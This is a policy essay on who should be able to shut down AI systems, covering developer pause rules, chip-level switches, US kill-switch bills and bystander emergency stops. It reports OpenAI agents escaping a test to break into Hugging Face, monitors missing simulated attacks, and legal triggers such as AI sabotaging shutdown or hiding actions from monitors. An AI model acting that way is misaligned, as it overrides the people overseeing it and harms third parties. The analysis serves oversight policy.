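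RedState's *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (2026) objects that even this bill sounds like the federal government telling a company how to make its products. The objection is accurate, but it applies equally to the rule that requires a lever on every lawnmower.

A more serious weakness is that the bill, as Kennedy described it, applies to models that companies sell. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind the July incident, so such a rule would not have covered it. The House bill has a similar gap because it covers systems that companies offer to others.

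Kennedy told Everett and Gold that passing an AI bill would be impossible before the November elections, and probably in the session after them too. By early December 2026 the Senate had not passed his bill, and the House bill of the same name, which Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced on 24 September, had not become law. Both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, sponsors the rival bill, which would let the government order a shutdown.

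### How OpenAI made pausing the default

The holder of a switch must also decide when to use it, and OpenAI adopted a pause rule for this purpose after July. An AI monitor reads a model's written reasoning during training and testing, and pages researchers and security engineers when the model does something misaligned or dangerous. If the alert is in the most severe category, OpenAI must pause unless staff can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI requires this monitoring for training and tests in which a model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released in the summer.

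The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour even if everything went to plan. The new monitoring requires roughly 20 per cent extra computing, according to the same article.

An automatic pause matters most when staff cannot tell in time whether an alarm is real. Suppose that 10 out of 100 severe alerts are real, and that in half an hour staff can confirm 4 of the real ones and dismiss 60 of the false ones. That leaves 36 unresolved alerts, 6 of them real. Letting those runs continue until somebody proves the danger would miss 6 necessary stops, while pausing them until somebody proves a false alarm would miss none but cause 30 unnecessary stops. Pausing is the better rule if a missed stop does more than five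 times as much harm as an unnecessary one, which is probably true of an internal test that staff can restart the next day.

The new rule also leaves staff to decide only whether a severe alert is a false alarm. On 27 June, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. The alarm was not false, so the new rule would have required them to pause the test if the alert counted as severe. Whoever sets the severity levels now has much of the discretion that the staff on call had in June.

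OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. However, the company improved its monitoring with hindsight, targeting the kinds of behaviour seen in July, so the monitor may do worse on an unfamiliar problem. A pause rule also does nothing about a danger that sets off no alarm. Anthropic ran its own monitor ten times on 40 simulated attacks. According to Axios, half of the attacks escaped the monitor in all ten runs, and it caught only 8 every time.

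OpenAI eventually wants shutdown to be fully autonomous for severe problems. This would end the half-hour wait, and no engineer would have to decide at night whether to halt a colleague's work. But it would also remove the person who might recognise a false alarm before the system stops. Staff would then have more say over restarts than over stops. OpenAI says it is drawing up clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

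### Nvidia's case against a switch in the chip

Nvidia's position favours the owner of the hardware. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, on the company's blog, Reber argues that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers. Nvidia's chips run MRI scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars as well as AI models. Good security relies on several layers of protection, so that no single flaw can shut a system down. A switch wired into every chip would create such a flaw, and customers could not remove it.

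Reber's precedent is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but let the government decrypt them through key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the key. Security researchers found fundamental flaws in the system, and users trusted it less simply because the government had access.

The comparison with chip licences only partly holds. Clipper's escrowed keys gave access to private communications, whereas the holder of a licensing key could stop a chip but not read its data. Reber also attacks secret backdoors, and a published licensing scheme would not be secret. But his warning about a single point of failure does apply to the authoriser's private key, because anyone who forced its holder to withhold licences could eventually disable every chip that depended on that key.

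Some supporters of a chip switch point out that phone owners can already locate or wipe a lost phone remotely. Reber replies that these are optional software features under the user's control. He compares a hardwired switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, in case the dealer decides the buyer shouldn't be driving. Nvidia could therefore sell an off-switch that the customer controls without contradicting Reber's argument. In September 2026 it launched Sentry, a product that monitors agents and quarantines any that go outside their boundaries. Sentry would be consistent with his argument if the customer chooses to use it and sets the boundaries.

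The car analogy works best when the driver can be trusted. Chip licences are partly meant for cases where the owner is the danger, such as a buyer of smuggled chips, and an owner-controlled switch offers no protection in those cases. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, because foreign customers may avoid chips that an American authority can turn off. Its security argument could still be right, but that interest is a reason to look for support from people who don't sell chips.

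### When the developer and the owner disagree

Suppose a hospital buys scheduling software from a vendor, which built it on a developer's model and runs it on rented servers. If the hospital wants to stop the software and the vendor objects, the hospital should probably prevail, since it can stop its own copy without affecting other customers. The answer is less clear if the developer wants to withdraw the model because the model has falsified records elsewhere, while the hospital has seen nothing wrong and has a full day of surgery booked. The developer knows more than the hospital about the danger but less about the harm a shutdown would do there. The server owner may also have a view, and could cut off both of them.

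Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro that losing a model could disrupt a company's work overnight, and that a switch without clear standards could do economic harm. Guccione thinks smaller companies are most at risk because they are likely to depend on the same few models. Both recommend preparing for a shutdown, and Barlet suggests having alternative models available. Having alternatives would also make the developer's decision easier, because a mistaken shutdown does less damage when customers can use another model. Contracts could require the developer to give notice when there is time, and to withdraw only the affected function where possible.

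Some customers regard the developer's control as a danger in itself, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. They may prefer a model they can run without the developer. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, announced Ergo, a model that customers can modify and run on their own hardware. Amazon can stop offering Ergo on its own servers, but it has no switch for copies elsewhere. The developer's speed and access don't help with those copies, which only the operator or the owner of the hardware can stop.

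### Whether the cost of stopping makes developers too slow

Stopping costs the developer money, which gives it a reason to stop late or not at all. OpenAI's decision to continue on 27 June fits this pattern, though it could also have been an honest mistake. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites further evidence, a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule.

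A company that writes its own stop rule also interprets it. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that experts think the models behind the July incident may have crossed a threshold at which OpenAI's policy required it to pause their development. OpenAI has since begun rewriting that policy, which it says no longer fits the systems it is building.

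Developers do sometimes stop even when it hurts their business. OpenAI halted some of its training for two weeks in the summer. On 25 September it paused training of its most capable models, and three days later it announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. At the end of November Anthropic said it would delay pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. All these decisions held back future products, and none withdrew a service that customers were already paying for, which would be a harder test. OpenAI's pauses also followed serious incidents.

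According to Phillips, OpenAI's leaders wrote that shared safety standards are essential to keep more cautious companies from being at a competitive disadvantage. But agreeing to slow down together carries a legal risk. Four subscribers to AI services have sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that a coordinated slowdown broke antitrust law.

One remedy is to make developers pay for the damage they cause. In the earlier example, the developer bore only a tenth of the losses from a missed stop, which raised its threshold for shutting the system down to about 9 per cent. Full liability for missed stops would bring the threshold back to 1 per cent.

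This assumes that the developer bears all the losses from a false stop, but often it doesn't. If a hospital cancels operations, most of the loss falls on the hospital and its patients. A developer that paid for all the damage from missed stops but only a tenth of the damage from false ones would stop far too readily, at a probability of about 0.1 per cent. Liability therefore has to cover both errors. Even then, a company cannot pay out more than it has, so liability gives the weakest protection against the largest disasters. Liability is also slow. The US Federal Trade Commission was still demanding documents about recent security incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October, according to Lau and colleagues' *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

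Customers might reward caution sooner than courts do. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that developers who can shut down their agents will release products faster and win customers from competitors who can't. This gives developers a good reason to build a switch but a weaker one to use it, since those customers also want the service to stay up.

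OpenAI's default pause addresses hesitation more directly, because staff need evidence to keep going rather than having to argue for a stop. The company can still change the rule, classify fewer alerts as severe or accept weak evidence of a false alarm, so outsiders need a way to check how it applies the rule.

Some checks of this kind already exist. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research independently investigated the models' behaviour in the July incident and published a report. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which have been patched. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that provides for external auditors and an independent committee to review their findings. California has passed laws to certify independent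 AI evaluators and register AI auditors.

Auditors could test whether a switch works and check whether the developer paused when it received severe alerts. A developer would find it harder to ignore its own rule if it expected these checks. But even an auditor who saw the 27 June decision in OpenAI's logs that night would have had no authority to stop the test.

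## The case for giving the power to a government

Unlike an auditor, a government can order a developer to stop and punish it if it refuses.

Many of the people who would be hurt if a developer failed to shut down its AI system have no dealings with that developer, so they can't take their money elsewhere as a distrustful customer could. Hugging Face had no part in the test that led to July's break-in. Perez recounts that about 700 OpenAI agents joined the attack, and that Hugging Face stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could defend its own servers, but it could not switch off the agents, and at first it did not know whom to ask.

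A government order matters most when the developer's interests conflict with the public's. In the earlier example, this happens when the probability of danger is between 1 and about 9 per cent. In that range the developer would keep the system running, while a government that counted everyone's losses would order a shutdown. Officials will only count everyone's losses if they have to answer for outages as well as disasters.

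A government can also bind every developer in its territory at once. Perez describes how antivirus firms, domain registries and service providers formed a voluntary group to contain the Conficker computer worm, which began to spread in November 2008. One participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do, because they'd quit". The accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 has the same weakness. President Trump called it "morally binding", and it contains nothing about halting a system. A law would spare cautious developers the disadvantage of stopping alone and carry less antitrust risk than an agreement among companies.

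Officials answer to voters and courts in a way that a company's managers do not. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Another poll, cited in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), found that 86 per cent of voters support requiring a guaranteed ability to shut down powerful models, though this does not show whether they want an official to control the switch.

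Courts do check officials, but imperfectly. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster in 2010, the US Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the order because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then replaced the order with another that had the same effect, and an appeals court held that this was not contempt of court.

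Governments already stop automated systems where they have the legal power. Agencies or executives ordered 58 of the 241 stops in Perez's incident data, and courts ordered 41, together 41 per cent. California, for example, suspended the permits of the robotaxi company Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. But a general-purpose AI model in the United States doesn't need a permit that an official could suspend.

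### What the AI Kill Switch Act would let officials order

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a shutdown power over such models in the U.S. House with the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026). Its $100 million computing threshold is measured at American cloud prices, and its $500 million threshold for the previous year's revenue includes affiliates' earnings from the system. The bill covers a company only if it also runs the system and offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar. It exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses.

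Both thresholds could leave gaps. If cloud prices halve, a developer can use twice as much computing before the bill applies. A newly released model earned nothing the year before, so on a strict reading its developer would be exempt just when people know least about the model. The Secretary of Homeland Security could close these gaps when updating the two definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

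Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model answering requests, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the model down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring a graduated set of measures, including slowing the model, limiting its computing power, disabling one capability, and moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. Switching to an earlier version could make a shutdown only an inconvenience for a hospital, as long as that version did not have the same fault.

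The Secretary could order a company to act only after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred outside a test:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system did something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
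- Control of the system was lost, which the bill defines as the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The Secretary therefore could not act on a forecast, however well founded, but would not always have to wait for harm, because only the second kind of incident requires it. If a model concealed its actions from a monitor, for example, the Secretary could order a shutdown before anyone was hurt. The fourth kind is broad enough to include fairly ordinary faults. But a dangerous capability that users might exploit, the worry behind the June order to Anthropic, would probably not count as an incident until someone had exploited it with terrible results.

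Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill might not have covered that incident. It applies only to systems offered to others, which would have excluded the unreleased model. It also has an exclusion for tests, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the incident began inside an internal test. A lawyer could argue that this exclusion ended when the agents escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws) as testing in a controlled environment. However, the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it does not define.

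The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, but would not need their agreement. The action would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. That test does not require the Secretary to weigh how the stop would harm people who rely on the model. The bill mentions possible disruption to critical infrastructure only as something to consider when writing the general rules. In terms of the earlier formula, the order depends on M but not on F.

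The Secretary of Homeland Security would have the authority to order a shutdown, but the developer would carry it out. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the department would have no direct access to developers' servers and no universal switch. The company would have to comply "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where it could, and confirm that it had acted. The department would then check by audit, inspection or other means. Keeping the weights would let investigators study the model and make a restart possible, but somebody would have to guard them.

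A company that defied an order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. That would ruin a small firm, but a company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from the model would take in more than the maximum penalty each day by leaving it on. For the largest developers, the more serious threat is probably that the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the law.

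The company would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and a petition not answered by then would count as refused. A company that had done nothing wrong might therefore wait a week to learn the outcome. It would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

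The bill contains no rule about restarting. An order has no expiry date, the Secretary does not have to state what would end it, and nobody has the job of certifying that the model is safe again. If a developer repairs the fault in the third month, the deadlines for both the petition and the court case will have passed, and the bill provides no procedure for asking to resume. The Secretary could presumably lift the order, but would have no duty to consider doing so.

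### Acting before the incident

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a U.S. House bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce act on a danger that has not yet caused an incident. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on the same day as Lieu's bill. Anthropic has circulated a third design among congressional offices. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, it would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge.

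| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What justifies a stop | One of four kinds of incident has occurred | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | An imminent risk on the same scale |
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
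| Models used only inside the company | Not covered | Covered, including during development | Covered |
| Other federal agencies | Keep their existing powers | May not restrict a model on this ground | May not suspend a model |
| Status in early December 2026 | In a House committee | In a House committee | Not introduced; Anthropic is revising it |

The FRONTIER Act's suspension power applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It has no revenue test, so it would cover a laboratory that had never sold anything. The risk must come from a model that helps with a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. An order would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid it by making a slightly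 different copy.

The bill also deals with restarts. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment, that would last at most 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made new findings based on the facts at that time. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them. A developer could apply at any time to have an order lifted, for example after repairing the fault, and would get an answer within 14 days.

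When the government acts early, its first order may rest on thin evidence. A developer could demand a hearing within the Commerce Department, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. But until a final order replaced it, courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. An innocent developer could lose its main product for six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence.

The threshold may also be too high. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum analysis of the bill, observes that the government would learn of many incidents but could act only on large ones. Developers would have to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, the Secretary would receive a report, but could stop the model only after finding a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

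Anthropic's draft bill uses a similar threshold and adds a role for a judge. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a defence of the draft by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino argues that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, so a court should apply a meaningful standard, and that courts already act quickly on urgent workplace dangers. Thezvi replies that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with an advanced model could be impossible to undo, so the government should take the model down first and argue about it afterwards.

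If the Secretary can shut down a model before a judge approves, the developer and its customers lose service during the dispute. Requiring approval first leaves everyone the model endangers at risk during that time. The Secretary should therefore be able to act first when the model could cause irreversible harm and the outage would not. This argument is weaker for a model that hospitals rely on, because some of the harm from an outage there is also irreversible.

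Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft bill could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. The argument depends on the clause that bars other agencies from acting. Cimino says the draft would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls, but CNA says the text explicitly prohibits any other department or officer from suspending a model. If CNA's account is right, the government would trade a crude power it now has for one that needs a judge's approval. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company will rewrite part of the draft. Cimino said the revision would make clearer that states could still regulate a lab's ability to shut down its models.

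None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before its term ends in early January, but in late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. On 19 November Trahan published a revised summary of the FRONTIER Act, but not a revised text. The summary would let states keep stricter rules. The new Congress will be more favourable, with Democratic majorities that Lau and colleagues put at 259 or more in the House and 56 in the Senate. However, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so even a united Democratic party would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

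### What laws outside Congress allow

Other jurisdictions have enacted powers to stop AI systems, most of them narrow. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stopping requirements in only seven: the EU's AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's AI law and a Californian law on labelling AI-generated content. The Californian law counts only if "stopping" is read loosely. It requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

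Perez left out laws on particular activities, such as driving, so the count understates what governments can do about robotaxis. It more accurately reflects their power over general-purpose models and agents. Only the EU's Act, the older Korean law and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system in operation. No law in the survey covers the chips, the servers or the power supply, and none specifies who may authorise a restart or what evidence that requires.

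Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, law since 2024, requires the supplier of a high-risk system to build in a stop button for the operator's staff to use. The button must halt the system "in a safe state", which the Act does not define. The operator must also suspend its use of the system if it has reason to think that following the supplier's instructions may be dangerous, but it may have no independent way to find the risk. National authorities can order a company to correct or withdraw a system that breaks the rules, and give it up to fifteen working days to do so.

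Article 93 lets the European Commission require the developer of a general-purpose model, the kind that underlies chatbots and agents, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. Unlike the flat American penalties, the maximum fine grows with the company's turnover. But the power concerns a model's availability on the market, and the article sets up no emergency procedure for halting a model that is already causing harm.

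Korea's older law, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, is closer to an emergency switch. Since 2020 it has let the head of any central government agency require a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. However, the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so an agency could order a company to use a switch it never had to install. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, does not fix this. It lets the minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

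Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides duties more fully than any other that Perez found. After a serious incident, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The authorities can also require a suspension. China's rules let regulators suspend a service whose provider refuses to correct it, but their main purpose is to control information.

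The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026. In 2024, California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training and every derivative they controlled, but the governor vetoed it. The state's current law on advanced models requires developers to report serious incidents, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It does not give the officials who receive the reports any power to stop the model.

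### Whether officials would know enough

A developer knows its model far better than a ministry does. An official who doesn't understand the model may shut down the wrong system, or be persuaded not to shut down one that should be stopped. Perez notes that regulators are only beginning to build the capacity to evaluate models, and that for now they depend on what the developer tells them.

Aviation regulators also depend on what manufacturers tell them. They cope because airlines have their own engineers and must report faults by law, and because independent investigators examine accidents. The FRONTIER Act would create a rough equivalent by requiring the largest developers to hire a government-licensed evaluator and give it access to unredacted records at any time. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic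 risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary would need to understand the model well enough to judge a specialist's warning, but not as well as its engineers do.

This helps only if the evaluator is willing to give the warning. The developer would choose and pay the evaluator, and a strict evaluator might lose business to a lenient one. The bill requires evaluators to show that they are independent of the industry and lets the government revoke their licences, but it shields them from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they committed wilful misconduct. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an evaluator. The Secretary could suspend a smaller developer's model, but would have much less information about it.

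The developer's advantage in knowledge may also be shrinking. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP that it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do. If even the developer cannot explain an alarming result, its greater knowledge is a weaker reason to let it decide alone.

### Whether officials could act in time

Perez considers courts and agencies least suited to a catastrophe that unfolds faster than they can act. The deadlines in the American bills support this view. The AI Kill Switch Act gives a company 15 days to report an incident, and the FRONTIER Act gives an evaluator three days to pass on a warning, while OpenAI aims to pause a dangerous test within about an hour. An official who learns days later that agents were breaking into another company's servers would be too late to stop the break-in.

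Most of that delay comes before officials know about the problem. They can act quickly once they have decided, and in June they gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw its models. Shorter reporting deadlines would therefore help more than a faster appeals process, and so would making a single office responsible for responding to reports. The American executive order on AI security divides its tasks among five senior officials without naming a lead, and in Korea the head of any central agency may order a shutdown, so each can easily assume that another will.

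Governments can also be slow to act for the same reason as companies. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, and Europe's regulator followed on 12 March. The United States, where Boeing is based, acted on 13 March, after the other main aviation regulators. One case proves little, but a government that wants its AI industry to get ahead of other countries' may hesitate in the same way.

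However, a government does not have to act first. It can require developers to pause their systems automatically when certain alarms go off, and reserve its own shutdown order for a developer that refuses to pause or a danger that involves several companies. An order that takes two days, though far too slow to interrupt an agent in the middle of an attack, is fast enough to stop a company from running the same model again the following week.

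## The case for letting citizens or bystanders stop a system

When a machine is already hurting someone, even a fast official order comes too late. In the first minute, usually only the victim and people nearby can act. On this view, people in danger should not need permission to stop the machine. Some of them never agreed to the risk, such as a pedestrian pinned against a wall by a delivery robot.

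American law already gives workers a weaker version of this right. Perez cites *Whirlpool v. Marshall*, a 1980 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a worker's right to refuse a task that he reasonably believes would kill or seriously injure him. Refusing gets the worker away from the danger but leaves the machine running. The right to refuse doesn't help a passer-by, who has no task to refuse, whereas a stop button can protect both the worker and the passer-by.

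Another argument is that bystanders are harder to capture than officials. Someone who wants a dangerous system to keep running can bribe, threaten or replace a chief engineer or a minister, but can hardly do that to everyone who might walk past a robot. Passers-by also have no revenue to protect and no national industry to promote. Yet they have little say over AI. In almost all the AI laws and policies that Perez surveyed, the decision to stop a system relies on knowledge from the regulated company. On escalators and railways, what an ordinary person can see has long been enough reason to raise the alarm.

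### The emergency-stop rule for machines

Engineers have worked out in detail how to build a switch that a frightened person can use safely. The international standard for emergency stops, ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), applies to nearly all machinery except hand-held tools and machines that an emergency stop would not make safer. It requires that a single human action trigger the stop. The stop must override the machine's other operations but not interfere with other protective functions, such as freeing a trapped person or putting out a fire.

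According to IDEC's *ISO13850*, a guide from a company that makes these switches, the standard requires the buttons to be within reach of "the operator and others who could need to actuate them". In a fenced factory those people are mostly staff, but on a public escalator they include every rider. The buttons are red, on a yellow background where practicable, and should carry no text, so that nobody loses time reading.

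Pressing an emergency stop button has to end the dangerous movement without creating new hazards. The standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes between cutting power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop before cutting power. The choice matters because some parts may need to stay on. For example, cutting the current to a magnetic chuck could release the piece of metal it is holding.

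The machine then stays off until somebody deliberately releases the button. Releasing it must not restart the machine, because restarting must require a separate command. The instructions must also tell staff to find out why someone pressed the button before they release it. A bystander therefore has the authority to stop the machine but not to restart it. Some buttons also accept padlocks, which protect workers in a danger zone much as the trapped key protects someone inside a kiln.

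The most important clause for AI says designers must ensure that the decision to press the button "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". In the earlier formula, this means making F, the loss from a false stop, small enough for a stranger to ignore. If a missed stop would be a thousand times as bad as a false one, pressing is right once the probability of danger exceeds about 0.1 per cent, as it will in almost any honest alarm.

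EU law requires an emergency stop on most machinery, and the regulation that replaces the current directive on 20 January 2027 keeps that requirement. A stop button that people nearby can reach is therefore an ordinary safety feature on many robots.

### Why a model serving millions is different

Letting bystanders stop a system works when they can see the hazard and stopping is safe. A large AI model meets neither condition. Each user sees only their own conversations, and no ChatGPT user could have seen OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face in July. A shutdown would also cut off hospitals and businesses that the person pressing the button knows nothing about.

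The number of users makes this worse. Suppose 100 million people use a model every day and each has a button that stops it for everyone. If one user in ten million presses it without good reason each day, the model will go down ten times a day. Only people standing beside an escalator can press its stop button, but anyone with an internet connection could press one on a website, including someone running thousands of fake accounts.

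Machinery engineers partly address this problem with the "span of control", the part of the machinery that a button stops. It normally covers the whole machine, but IDEC explains that it can be smaller where stopping everything would create new hazards. For AI, a sensible span for ordinary users is their own conversation or agent, which they should be able to stop at any time without giving a reason. A mistaken stop would then have little effect on other people unless they depended on that agent's work.

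### The trapped man at Davis station

Even where both conditions hold, people may not use the switch, as a fatal escalator accident near Boston showed. Steven McCluskey, 40, fell at Davis station in Somerville shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, and his clothing trapped him at the bottom of the escalator. The Nightly's *Escalator accident* reports that surveillance video shows more than a dozen commuters walking past. Two people pulled at him briefly and moved on, according to Perez.

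According to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026), a passer-by called emergency services after roughly 18 minutes. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator at 5:21.

Everyone who passed had the ability and the authority to stop the escalator. Spreading authority so widely may have left nobody feeling responsible, though we can't tell from the video what people were thinking. Some may not have noticed the button or known they were allowed to press it. The case also seems unusual. Perez cites a study of security-camera footage from several countries, which found that at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts.

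After the death, the transit authority ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. On 31 July, the same escalator caught a woman's clothing. The person ahead of her pressed the button, and she escaped with a hand injury, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). Perez puts the delay at about two minutes. A transit authority spokesperson says in Elevator World's *MBTA Escalator's Incident Resulting in Man's Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026) that "any member of the public" may stop an escalator in an emergency.

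City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) describes an earlier rescue, in June, when passers-by stopped an escalator after loose clothing trapped someone, who was unhurt. The two rescues suggest that a public stop button can work when people know about it, so a law that put buttons on robots would need to pay for publicity too. They don't prove that the campaign worked, and news coverage of the death may have taught people just as much.

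### False alarms and the railway passenger's handle

Bystanders can also press a button without good reason. An escalator's emergency button stops it at once and can throw riders off their feet, whereas an ordinary stop by staff can slow it gently over about a metre and a half. It may also be impossible to find out who pressed the button. In 1997, Maryland's highest court refused to presume that a department store was at fault for an escalator's sudden stop, since anyone could have pressed the button.

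Stopping a train also affects people elsewhere on the line, because the trains behind it have to stop too. In 1868, British law first required a way for passengers to alert the crew. By 1933 the rule book described a handle that passengers could pull to stop the train, with a £5 penalty for improper use. On current trains, Perez explains, the alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations it alerts the driver, who decides where to stop and can carry on to the next platform, where passengers can get off safely.

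Misuse is rare but disruptive. The British train company Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. The company carries tens of millions of passengers a year, so this was less than one malicious alarm for every 100,000 journeys. Even that rate would be far too high for a switch that stopped every train in the country.

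Passing the decision to the driver creates a different danger, because passengers who see no response may leave the train on their own. In 2013 a carriage filled with smoke at Holland Park station on the London Underground. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and could not open the doors, and about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. At Clapham Common in 2023, around 100 of an estimated 500 passengers got themselves out of a train that was partly inside a tunnel. The alarms had worked, but nobody had told the passengers.

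A button for reporting a dangerous AI model would work like the alarm between stations, with the developer deciding what to do. The developer should confirm at once that a person has received the report, and then tell the sender what it decided. Otherwise, people who believe they are in danger may try something riskier.

### A chip in every robot or a card for every citizen

Some proposals would put a standard off-switch in every robot. In 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution that asked robot designers to include obvious kill switches. Deshapriya's *Safeguarding Humanity*, a forum post, would require every robot, including military ones, to power its main processor through a chip that nobody can reprogram. Cutting the power there would stop the robot whatever its software was doing. Deshapriya would let only the manufacturer or owner use the switch, not bystanders.

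A commenter on the post asked how a shutdown signal would reach the chip, since a robot could block the signal with foil and a fake signal could defeat a dead-man's switch. The commenter also warned that if few people held the codes, an accident or a coordinated attack could remove them all, but if many did, the codes would be more likely to leak to terrorists or hostile states. The commenter doubted that consumers, who struggle to keep track of their bank passwords, would help much in an uprising.

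Giving each person a separate card would avoid the need for one shared code. Suppose a country gives a stop card to each of its 50 million adults, and any card can halt every robot in the country. If one adult in a million misuses a card each year, deliberately or by mistake, all the robots will stop about once a week. For a 50 per cent chance of a year without misuse, the rate would have to fall to about one adult in 72 million.

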